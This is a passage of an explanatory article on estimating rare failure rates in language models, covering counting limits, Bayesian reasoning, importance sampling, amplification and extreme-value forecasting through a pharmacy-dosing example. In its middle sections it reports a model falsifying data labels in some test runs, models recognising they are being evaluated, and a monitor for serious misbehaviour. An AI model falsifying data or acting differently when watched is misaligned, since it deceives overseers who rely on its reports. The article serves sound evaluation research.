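| 2 | 6.30/n | 0.31% | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 0.53% | 10.5 years |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans a three-year test with no failures allowed, sees one failure and extends the test to 4.7 years gives a bad system two chances to pass. A system exactly at the limit would then pass about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

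In practice the pharmacy would want to fix the cause of the failure. Littlewood argues that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so a cautious assessor treats the repaired program as new and counts only the clean runs since the repair. The argument is stronger for a retrained model, because retraining may also change unrelated answers.

Some engineers have tried to avoid starting again by using reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the failure rate after each repair and extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.00077 as programmers removed six bugs. The curve reached the level needed for flight after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running. Later bugs take longer to find because the easy ones are found first. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which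 about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear once in 5,000 years.

Measuring a failure rate takes many more runs than putting an upper limit on it. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculate that estimating a rate to within 20 percent, at 95 percent confidence, requires observing about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures. For the pharmacy assistant, that would take about ten days of traffic at the starting rate of ten failures a day, but 96 years at one failure a year.

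### What a reported 0.0 percent means

The GPT-6 Astra card reports results from simulated workplaces. Without extra instructions about when to ask for the user's approval, the model scored 0.0 percent for destructive actions, service disruption, weakening security and circumventing restrictions. The table does not give the number of runs. Zero failures in 200 runs would support only a failure rate below 1.5 percent, while zero in 20,000 would support a rate below 0.015 percent. A score of 0.0 percent also may not mean zero failures, since one failure in 3,000 runs would round to 0.0 percent.

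The rate of service disruption is 0.3 percent with the extra instructions, which should make the model more careful. Without the counts, a reader can't tell whether the instructions made disruptions more likely or one run out of about 300 went wrong by chance.

Other results in the card are easier to use because they include counts. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do. The rule of three puts the second rate below 0.015 percent. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its own coding tasks with the new model, and its monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour but none at the highest severity. If the monitor missed no such cases, the rate at the highest severity is below about 1 in 18,000 for tasks like those. OpenAI cautions that finding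 no failures in its tests of whether the model obeys restrictions does not establish that it will respect every restriction elsewhere.

When tests find no failures, a developer may also be unable to tell which of two models fails less often. Reichherzer and colleagues wanted to know whether extra training had made the insecure equality test rarer. Two thousand runs of each model typically produced no failures, so both failure rates had the same upper limit and the results didn't show whether the training had worked. Telling the two rates apart by counting failures took a few hundred thousand runs in total. The researchers' method needs far fewer runs because it makes the failure artificially common, then calculates the original rate from the results.

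### How far testing can go

Butler and Finelli applied this kind of arithmetic to aircraft and reached a bleak conclusion. Their example is a system that may fail on one ten-hour flight in a billion, so its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. They calculated how long a test would take to produce one failure:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
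| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These times are optimistic, because one failure is too few for a confident estimate. The authors add that such systems usually cost too much to allow more than ten copies.

Butler and Finelli also found an exception. A system that receives inputs rarely but can process a test input quickly is much easier to check. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that acts once a day needs 1.32 years of testing instead of 1.14 million, and one that acts once a month needs 16 days. They set such systems aside because flight controls do not work this way.

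A language model is closer to the exception, because an operator can run thousands of copies on rented computers. If 10,000 copies each answered one question every ten seconds, they would produce 1.1 billion answers in under two weeks. But the pharmacy would also need 1.1 billion realistic questions and someone to grade the answers. At ten seconds per answer, one person would need about 1,500 working years to grade them all.

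Cars can't be copied as cheaply as software. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. This figure follows from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

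More common events take fewer miles to test for. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without either would be enough to show that a car does no worse. Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015. Its successor, Waymo, had driven about 39 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles as of 2024, according to the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). That is a seventh of the 275 million needed to test for deaths, and those cars were already carrying the public. Kalra and Paddock argued that developers could not collect enough miles before release.

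### Evidence other than tests

Butler and Finelli were writing about conventional software, and the rule of three does not depend on how a program works inside. Aircraft software has never passed a billion-hour test. Its makers rely on design rules, reviews, test coverage and proof. Littlewood is wary of deriving a reliability figure from that kind of evidence. He found little data on how reliable the software from any particular development process was, and even a good average would be weak evidence about the next program. The safety records of civil aircraft suggest that competent engineers have judged well, but competent engineers also produced the software failure that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket.

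A tester can try every input to a small conventional program, which gives more assurance than any sample could. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from Britain's defence laboratory, estimates that a 32-core computer could do this within a day for a program that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags, which have about 134 million combinations. A language model has far too many possible inputs to try them all, and trying each one once would still miss some failures because the same input can produce different outputs.

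So a learned model faces the same limit on testing as conventional software, with less of the other evidence to compensate for it. If the pharmacy had that evidence, an assessor could use Bayesian statistics to combine it with the tests and see how much it adds. The assessor states how plausible each failure rate was before testing, then gives more weight to the rates that make the test result likely.

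Littlewood reports that, without helpful prior evidence, a system that has run for some time without failure has only an even chance of running as long again. The simplest version of the calculation treats every failure rate as equally plausible at the start. After *t₀* hours without failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is then *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t₀*.

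Good prior evidence shortens the test. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an assessor who is 80 percent confident that a robot will never fail catastrophically in a certain situation. A method called conservative Bayesian inference accepts that one belief and assumes the worst about everything the assessor has not stated. For the pharmacy, the worst case is that the other 20 percent sits just above the limit, where a bad assistant is most likely to pass. If *c* is the number of failures that an assistant at the limit would produce during the test on average, then after a clean test

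*P(assistant is worse than the limit) = 0.2e⁻ᶜ / (0.8 + 0.2e⁻ᶜ)*

This falls to 5 percent when *c* is 1.56, so the pharmacy needs about 19 months of traffic without a failure instead of three years. An assessor who starts 90 percent confident needs nine months. One who starts 95 percent confident needs no test, so anyone who disagreed with that assessor beforehand gets no new evidence to change their mind.

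Even being 80 percent sure that a language model will never fail is hard to justify. The formula that turns its scores into probabilities never gives any token a probability of zero, so the claim is false unless the surrounding software removes the unlikely tokens. The pharmacy might instead say it is 80 percent sure the failure rate is below a tenth of the limit, which would require about 21 months. Being 80 percent sure that the rate is below the limit itself wouldn't help under the conservative method, because in the worst case a good assistant would be just under the limit and a bad one just over it, and a test can't tell them apart. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that how conservative a prior is depends on the claim and the data, so an assessor can't pick one pessimistic prior and reuse it everywhere.

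Littlewood's most promising case combines a complex system with a very simple backup. Suppose tests show that the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and the backup is so simple that engineers see only a 1 percent chance that it has any flaw. If a flaw in the backup is unrelated to failures of the main system, the pair fails with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶. Direct testing could hardly have supported a figure that low.

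The pharmacy has something similar in the few lines of code that compare the model's number with the label. If the model fails once in 100,000 requests and there is a 1 percent chance that the code is flawed, multiplying the two gives 1 in 10 million, or about 37 failures a year. That figure is an average over two situations. Most likely the code works and stops all 3,650 of the model's yearly failures, but there is a 1 percent chance that it stops none of them. The calculation also leaves out every answer that doesn't pass through the code.

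Engineers at Sizewell B had records of the development process, extensive tests and a large automated analysis of the code. Even so, according to Littlewood, the experts agreed that the evidence supported a failure rate of only one in 1,000 demands, rather than the one in 10,000 originally required.

### How a count can mislead

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent, that they are drawn from the operating conditions, and that the grader makes no mistakes. Real tests don't fully meet any of these assumptions.

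Test cases are often related. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sent each prompt three times to each of several models. No failure appeared in 81.7 percent of the prompt-model pairs, while several prompts failed all three times. Suppose the pharmacy's 2,000 runs consist of 200 questions in ten wordings each, and whether the assistant fails depends only on the question. Then the test contains 200 independent cases, and a test with no failures supports a failure rate below 1.5 percent rather than below 0.15 percent.

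More runs of the same kind may not help. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that an assessor who can't rule out strongly linked tests may have to become less confident as clean runs accumulate, because linked tests would also produce a long clean run. By contrast, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) found that, under its assumptions, doubts about independence barely change how much confidence a clean test justifies. Which result applies depends on what the assessor knew before the test, so varying the questions is safer than trying to decide between them.

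Test inputs also differ from real ones. OpenAI built many of its safety tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Such a test is useful for comparing two models, but multiplying its error rate by a million requests a day would not give the number of failures in real use. Tests can also omit inputs that occur in real use. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe programs with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. Years of clean records without that combination are no evidence of how the program will behave for a new customer whose equipment occasionally sends it. They conclude that the old and new inputs must have an identical distribution, not just a similar one. Tests drawn from real traffic come closest to meeting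 this condition.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research found that the new OpenAI model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41 percent of samples at one reasoning setting and 51 percent at a higher one. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

Grading errors distort the failure count most when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of a day's million answers are true failures, and the program that grades them has a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, meaning that it wrongly flags one acceptable answer in a thousand. It will raise about 1,000 false flags, so a pharmacy that reported the raw count would overstate its failure rate about a hundredfold. Subtracting the expected 1,000 doesn't fix the estimate, because the number of false flags varies by chance by about 32 from day to day,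 which is three times the number of failures the pharmacy wants to measure.

People can separate real failures from false alarms by reading every flagged answer. At a minute each, 1,010 flags take about 17 hours, which is manageable for one day's traffic. The full test of 1.1 billion answers would produce 1.1 million flags, and reading them would take one person about nine years of full-time work. OpenAI's monitor also has trouble with false alarms at its highest severity level, where every alert so far has been either false or triggered by an example made up to test it.

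Failures that the grader misses are harder to deal with because nobody reads the answers it passes. If it misses half of them, a run of tests with no detected failures provides half as much assurance, so 2,000 runs support only "below 0.3 percent", and the pharmacy's three years become six. The pharmacy can estimate the miss rate by slipping known overdoses into the answers, but the rule of three also applies to this estimate. If the grader catches all 300 planted overdoses, the pharmacy can conclude only that the miss rate is below 1 percent for overdoses like those it thought to plant.

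## Estimating failures too rare to count

The pharmacy would have to grade about 1.1 billion answers and find no failures to confirm its limit of one failure a year by counting. Several research groups have tried to estimate small failure rates from a few thousand answers instead. Some deliberately make the failure common, then calculate its original rate. Others measure how the risk grows among the worst requests in a test and extend the trend to a larger number of requests. Both approaches replace part of the counting with an assumption, so a tester needs to know when that assumption doesn't hold.

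The choice of method depends on why the failure is rare. If it comes from unlucky draws, the tester can pick a request and estimate how likely it is to fail. If it comes from unusual inputs, such an estimate doesn't help until somebody has found those inputs.

### Ten thousand answers to one request

Angell and colleagues started with plain counting. They took 313 harmful requests that a model should refuse, sent each one 10,000 times to five fairly small language models at a temperature of 1, and used another model to grade the answers. For comparison, they also collected a single answer to each request, produced by always picking the most likely token. The table gives the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer:

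| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A tester who collected one answer per request would have found five bad requests for Llama-3.1-8B and missed more than 220. The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but on more after about 1,000 samples per request.

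These percentages are the share of requests that failed at least once, so a request that fails once in 10,000 tries counts as much as one that fails half the time. Grader errors could also account for part of the rise. If the grader wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 10,000, then 10,000 acceptable answers to the same request will include at least one false flag 63 percent of the time. But if the grader is equally accurate for all five models, its false alarm rate can't be much above 1 in 50,000, because only 17.9 percent of Olmo-3-7B's requests received a flag. False flags could then explain at most 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points.

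The experiment used more than 15 million answers but still couldn't measure the rarest failures. If a request fails once in 100,000 tries, 10,000 answers will usually contain no failures.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, draws answers from a copy of the model altered to fail more often. It then weights each failure to correct for the alteration.

Let *P(y)* be the chance that the original model gives the answer *y* to a fixed request, and *Q(y)* the chance that the altered copy does. Let *h(y)* be 1 if the answer fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is the total chance of all failing answers, and multiplying and dividing by *Q(y)* leaves it unchanged:

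*p = Σ P(y) · h(y) = Σ Q(y) · [P(y) / Q(y)] · h(y)*

The second sum is an average over answers from the altered copy. A tester can therefore draw *k* answers from the copy and calculate

*estimate = (1/k) · Σ [P(yᵢ) / Q(yᵢ)] · h(yᵢ)*

If the copy gives some wrong answer 10,000 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

Suppose the pharmacy assistant can overstate a dose in two ways when it answers one particular question, and the tester draws 1,000 answers from an altered copy:

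| Wrong answer | Chance in the original | Chance in the copy | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "800 mg" | 8 in a million | 8 in 100 | 0.0001 | 80 |
| "4,000 mg" | 2 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.0002 | 10 |

The weights add up to 80 × 0.0001 + 10 × 0.0002 = 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate, 1 in 100,000. The estimate has a standard error of about 10 percent, and counting failures of the original model would take about nine million answers to be as precise.

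The method is much less reliable if the copy rarely makes one of the mistakes. Suppose the copy outputs "4,000 mg" only once in 100,000 answers, which gives that answer a weight of 0.2. The answer will not appear in 99 tests out of 100, and the estimate from those tests will be about 20 percent too low. In the remaining test it will appear once and raise the estimate to about 21 times the true value. The method is unbiased, meaning that the average over many tests is right, but the pharmacy will probably run the test only once.

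Long answers make the weights less stable, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the altered copy gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5 percent higher than the original does, its probability for the whole answer is about 17,000 times the original's. Angell and colleagues reduced this problem by blending the copy's token probabilities with the original's, and used a tenth of the requests to choose the best settings.

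The estimates generally matched the counts from 10,000 answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The reduction is far smaller than in the pharmacy example because a real model can phrase a bad answer in thousands of ways, with very different weights. The method also worked on innocent requests, where the failure was flattering the user or making up facts, and the reduction was largest when those failures were rare. Some of the estimates for harmful requests were as low as five in a trillion, which 10,000 answers are too few to check.

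Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested importance sampling on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. In their most easily checked setting, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as counting for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even after they included the computation needed to prepare the altered copy. With 128 answers per estimate, 95 percent of the estimates for these events typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is impressive for events this rare, but the events were simple, such as certain tokens appearing in the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

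*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) raises two objections to importance sampling. First, the altered copy of the model must cover every kind of failure, and building such a copy usually requires the knowledge that the test was supposed to provide. Second, the altered copy has to fail many times during the test. These failures are harmless when the output is text that no customer will read, but an agent with access to real files would have to be tested on an isolated copy of them.

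### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Ordinary test runs seldom produced an insecure comparison of secret tokens, so Reichherzer and colleagues needed another way to tell whether extra training had made the failure rarer. Their method, called Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), requires the model from before and after the training, and the full token probabilities from both versions.

The software amplifies the failure by reversing the change that training made and continuing past the old model. Suppose training cut the odds of the insecure code to a fifth. One step back from the new model restores the old one. A second step makes the odds five times as high as in the old model, and a third makes them 25 times as high.

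The tester then has to choose how much amplification to use. If it is too weak, no failures appear. If it is too strong, nearly every answer fails and the rate can't rise any further. In between, the logarithm of the failure rate often rises in a nearly straight line. Grading answers at every setting would find this stretch but use up the labels (graded answers) that the method is meant to save. ALE instead measures how far the token probabilities move from the old model's as amplification increases, which requires no grading, and uses the shape of that curve to guess where the straight stretch ends. In the secret-token example, this gave a setting 4.5 steps beyond the old model.

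Of 1,024 answers at that setting, 124 failed, or about 12 percent. To get from there to the original rates, the tester also needs the slope of the line. ALE calculates it from the same 124 failures. The failure rate *P(α)* at amplification *α* is the sum of the chances of all failing answers, and differentiating its logarithm gives

*slope of log P(α) = average slope of log p(y, α) over the failing answers y*

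where *p(y, α)* is the chance of one particular answer at that amplification. The software already has the token probabilities, so it can calculate how each answer's chance would change. If the chosen setting is *α₀* and the slope there is *s*, the estimate for any other setting is

*P(α) = P(α₀) · exp[(α − α₀) · s]*

The pharmacy could use this to compare its assistant before and after retraining. Suppose 12 percent of answers overstate the dose at a point four steps beyond the old version and five beyond the retrained one, and the slope means each step back divides the rate by 8. The old version's rate is then 0.12/8⁴, about 1 in 34,000, and the retrained version's is 0.12/8⁵, about 1 in 270,000. An error in the slope affects the estimate more as the number of steps grows. If the true factor is 9 instead of 8, the estimate for the retrained version is 1.8 times too high.

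Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimated failure rates with direct counts, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three. The lowest rates were around 1 in 100,000, and each amplified measurement used about 1,000 labelled runs. Direct counting with the same number of labels often finds no failures. In a related set of 49 failure rates for short pieces of code, 30 had no failures in 1,024 ordinary runs.

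Besides the labelled runs, ALE uses many unlabelled ones to search for a good setting. For the short pieces of code, it generated about 50,200 answers and graded 14,300. Importance sampling along the same path, with settings chosen from a graded pilot, was typically off by a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for ALE, but it needed 56,100 graded answers. Importance sampling is the better choice if a parser can grade answers with almost no effort, but ALE would save a good deal of work if a pharmacist has to read them.

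The results were less even when the model had to write complete functions. This table shows five of the 12 rates in that experiment, with each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 would be a perfect match:

| Direct count, per 10,000 runs | Share of original failures also found in amplified runs | ALE's extrapolation | Reweighting the same runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
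| 1.0 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 39 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 290 | 99% | 1.16 | 1.02 |

When the amplified runs contained few of the original failures, reweighting could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 75. Extrapolation was usually more accurate for such runs, though in one case its estimate was too low by a factor of 8.

The rows with counts of 1.0 and 0.8 come from a task that shows how this can happen. The model had to read a file safely, and training taught it to use a safe loading command. In every failure in those two direct counts, the model used the safe command but mishandled an error, which made it fail the security test. Reversing the training mainly brings back a different mistake, using the unsafe command. The estimate of 0.86 may therefore be partly luck. The direct count behind it is also uncertain, since it rests on five failures in 50,000 runs.

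A tester can't know in advance how many of the original failures will turn up in the amplified runs. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore calculate both estimates from the same runs and use the reweighted estimate to check the other. If the two differ widely, the tester should distrust both. All the evidence comes from one eight-billion-parameter model writing short pieces of code. A stricter rule for choosing the setting rejected seven of 23 cases.

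Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, measured failure rates at several settings between a model and a less safe variant, then fitted a straight line to them. They tested how well this method separated requests that failed at least once in 100,000 runs from requests that never did. It was as accurate as counting failures and used up to 30 times fewer runs, although sorting requests in this way is easier than estimating their failure rates.

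A reader's comment on the article shows how extrapolation can go wrong. Suppose a model calls its user a "numbskull" once in a million answers and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, but the less safe variant only ever says "numbskull". Extrapolating back from the variant would give a rate of one insult in a million answers, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

### Splitting partial answers

Splitting methods leave the model unchanged and spend more of the computing time on answers that seem to be going wrong. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause the model at intervals while it writes many answers at once. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look risky. The software might replace those 10 with 500 copies that share their combined weight of 1 percent, and thin out the other 990 to 500 that share the remaining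 99 percent. The copies then continue differently because the model draws new tokens at random. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that end in failure. This estimate is unbiased however the software groups the answers, but a poor grouping wastes computing time.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a small story-writing model that wrote an offensive story about once in 80,000 tries. Their best grouping, based partly on the model's internal state, was about twice as efficient as counting. Grouping unfinished stories by how offensive they already were did worse than counting, because early sentences are a poor guide to whether a story will become offensive. Even with the best grouping, estimates varied between runs by more than the failure rate. The clearest advantage appeared when they widened the definition of an offensive story afterwards. The best versions of their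 method could reuse the old answers with an error of 1 or 2 percent, while two methods that had aimed at the original definition gave estimates about 60 percent too low. A pharmacy that expects to revise its definition of a failure might value this reuse more than speed.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use another approach from physics in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. Their software repeatedly rewrites the end of an answer, favouring versions closer to the rare event, and then corrects for that bias. They used it to study how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read.

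### Finding the inputs that fail

All these estimates are for a fixed request, but the pharmacy wants a failure rate for its whole traffic. It can draw questions at random from the operating conditions, estimate *p(x)* for each and take the average. This works well if 10,000 of a day's million customers phrase their question confusingly and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a bad answer. A sample of 1,000 questions will include about ten confusing ones, and the average will come to 1 in 100,000, give or take about a third. If the pharmacy instead checked a single answer to each of the 1,000 questions, it would find a failure in only one out of a hundred such tests.

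Averaging doesn't help with the ten customers a day who ask about grains, because a sample of 1,000 questions has only a 1 percent chance of including one of theirs. The tester has to put more of these questions into the test and reweight the results. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the formula for inputs that lead a model to produce one particular token. The formula is the same as for answers, except that the weight is the request's share of real traffic divided by its share of the test. If half of 1,000 test questions are about grains, each grain question has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. All 500 fail, so the estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.00002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000.

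In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such inputs in arithmetic word problems. They generated about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing its names and numbers. In a problem about a juggler, 82 percent of one model's failures occurred when 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. Their software starts by sampling all values equally, finds those that appear in failures, samples them more often and repeats. It always keeps some of the original mix so that no rarely sampled input gets an enormous weight.

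The method matched the precision of ordinary sampling with up to 156 times fewer runs. The size of this reduction depends on how concentrated the failures are. Kim and colleagues took a majority vote over several answers to each question, which removes many chance errors and leaves the questions that a model consistently gets wrong. For one model, raising the number of votes from 4 to 16 increased the reduction from a factor of 3.7 to 16.4. They also found that two models with more than 99.9 percent accuracy on the same problem had failure rates that differed by a factor of 2.4.

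This approach needs only the model's answers, so a customer who rents a model can use it. But the tester must know which features of a question to vary. A pharmacy could write templates with slots for the medicine, the patient's age and the unit. The software would quickly show that grains cause failures, but only if someone had included grains in the list of units.

### Extrapolating from the worst test requests

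In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the risk from untested requests. They estimated *p(x)* for each request in a test set, then used the ten highest values to calculate how much higher the maximum is likely to be in a larger set. Anthropic's summary of the work, which has the same title, compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

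The calculation begins by turning each probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

*ψ = −log(−log p)*

A probability of 1 in a million has a score of −2.63, and 1 in 100,000 has a score of −2.44. More dangerous requests have higher scores. The two logarithms spread out very small probabilities, and any forecast score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions the share of requests above a high score falls in a regular way:

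*log(share of requests scoring above ψ) = aψ + b*

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores. In a set of *n* requests, the worst should be near the level that only one request in *n* exceeds. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives

*ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a*

Suppose the pharmacy tests 1,000 questions. The tenth worst has a failure probability of 1 in a million, the worst has one of 1 in 100,000, and the other eight fall on the line between them. The tenth worst of 1,000 is roughly what one would expect as the worst of 100, so a tenfold increase in questions raised the top score by 0.18. Extending the line adds another 0.18 for each further tenfold increase:

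| Number of questions | Failure probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 780 | forecast |

The worst question in a day's traffic would produce an overdose about once in 780 tries, although no question in the test had a rate nearly that high.

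The worst request is not the same thing as the overall failure rate. Jones and colleagues also use the line to forecast the share of requests above a chosen danger level, and the chance of at least one failure when each of *n* requests gets one answer:

*1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)*

The pharmacy would care most about this last figure, since it can be high even when no single question is especially dangerous.

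The main experiment tested forecasts of the risk that Claude models would give out dangerous information. Each forecast used a test set of 100 to 1,000 requests to estimate the risk from the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

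The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), even though 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so a large ratio could still mean a negligible difference in risk. The researchers mostly calculated the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick but ignores every other way to say the same thing. In a smaller experiment that sampled real answers and looked for a keyword, the average error was a factor of 1.5, though the worst requests there often had high failure rates.

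Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as in the test set, and assumed that later requests come from the same distribution as the test. With a test set of 1,000 questions, a forecast for a day of the pharmacy's traffic is just within that range, but a forecast for a year's traffic, 365 million questions, is far outside it.

The forecast also needs a reliable *p(x)* for every test request, which importance sampling can supply. Angell and colleagues combined the two methods on 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests. Estimates from 30 percent of the rewordings predicted the worst risks among the other 70 percent well, but the second group had only 2.3 times as many requests as the first.

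### When the worst requests are missing from the test

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out mathematically where these forecasts go wrong. The method assumes that the scores of the worst requests follow a straight line, and that the test set is large enough to show it. Even when both assumptions hold, fitting the line to the top ten scores makes the forecast too high on average for nearly any realistic size of test and deployment. This error is safer than underestimating the risk, and it agrees with the finding that Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only about a third of the time.

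A curve in the true scores can add to this bias or partly cancel it. The forecast is even higher than it should be if very dangerous requests become rare faster than the line predicts, and it may be too low if they become rare more slowly. Schwarzer and Niekum found that the curve's shape varied greatly across several measures of a large collection of real chatbot conversations, and also with sample size, so no single correction would suit all the measures.

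The dangerous error occurs when the test set lacks a rare kind of request that real traffic contains. The pharmacy's 1,000 questions will almost certainly include none about grains. The line is then based only on ordinary questions and gives a forecast of 1 in 780 for the worst question of the day, even though ten customers are asking a question that fails every time. The tester could not detect this from the ten highest scores. By the rule of three, the pharmacy would have to draw about 300,000 questions to be 95 percent sure of including one about grains.

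Even an accurate forecast gives only the level that one request in *n* exceeds on average, not an upper limit. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the worst of *n* requests will exceed that level about 63 percent of the time.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried training the model further to make its worst risks easier to forecast. Their software repeatedly splits a pool of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecasts the worst risks in the large set from the small one, and adjusts the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast. The forecasts were too high to begin with, so an early version often reduced the error by making the model worse. The researchers therefore blocked any adjustment that would raise a task's risk.

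They tested this on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that had to keep a one-word password secret. Most prompts in the pool were moderately difficult, and a rare group was much more dangerous. On passwords not used in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error for the worst prompt about 60-fold. It made leaks about as unlikely as ordinary safety training did, while changing the model's other behaviour far less. In a second experiment, a program learned to cross a grid while avoiding traps, and the forecast error fell about 14-fold. Ordinary training reduced the error just as much, but simply correcting the forecasts afterwards worked better on the model trained for predictability.

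These are small experiments with an artificial mix of easy and dangerous tasks, and the improvement was smaller in a brief trial with an eight-billion-parameter model. The training pools also contained the dangerous kind of task. A pharmacy that had never thought of grains would have no questions involving them in its pool, so this training might do little to reduce failures on such questions.

### Choosing a method

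| What the tester has | Method | What has to be true | Range tested so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Counting | The grader is accurate and the test resembles real use | Limited by the number of runs |
| Answers, plus a list of features to vary | Sampling failing inputs more often | Failures cluster in a few inputs on the list | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Token probabilities and an altered copy | Importance sampling | The copy makes every important kind of mistake | About 1 in 10,000 for full answers, 1 in a billion for simple events |
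| The model before and after training | ALE | The logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line | About 1 in 100,000 |
| The model's internal state | Weighted Ensemble | Unfinished answers show signs of trouble | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Failure probabilities for many requests | Extrapolation from the worst ten | The test includes every important kind of request | Up to about 1,000 times as many requests |

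A pharmacy that rents its model can count answers and sample troublesome inputs more often, but it would have to ask the developer to run ALE and importance sampling over answers, because both need full token probabilities. Even with full access, plain counting is the best choice when failures are common enough. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a test of 100,000 answers will contain about 100 failures, and the tester doesn't need to assume anything about altered copies or straight lines.

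The rarer a failure is, the more important it is to understand it. An overdose can be a wrong number, a wrong count of tablets or a wrong interval between doses, and an altered copy may make only one of these mistakes. The tester should check whether failures from ordinary use, even a handful, resemble the ones that the copy produces. Customer complaints help with this because they can reveal a kind of failure that the test left out.

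The best estimation method also depends on whether overestimates or underestimates do more harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on very small models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some methods often found no failing input and returned an estimate of zero. Among the others, a splitting method with little bias usually did best when both kinds of error were penalized equally, while a method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized much more. A pharmacy should prefer the method that overestimates, because a false alarm leads to some extra checking, while an underestimate could lead to someone being poisoned.

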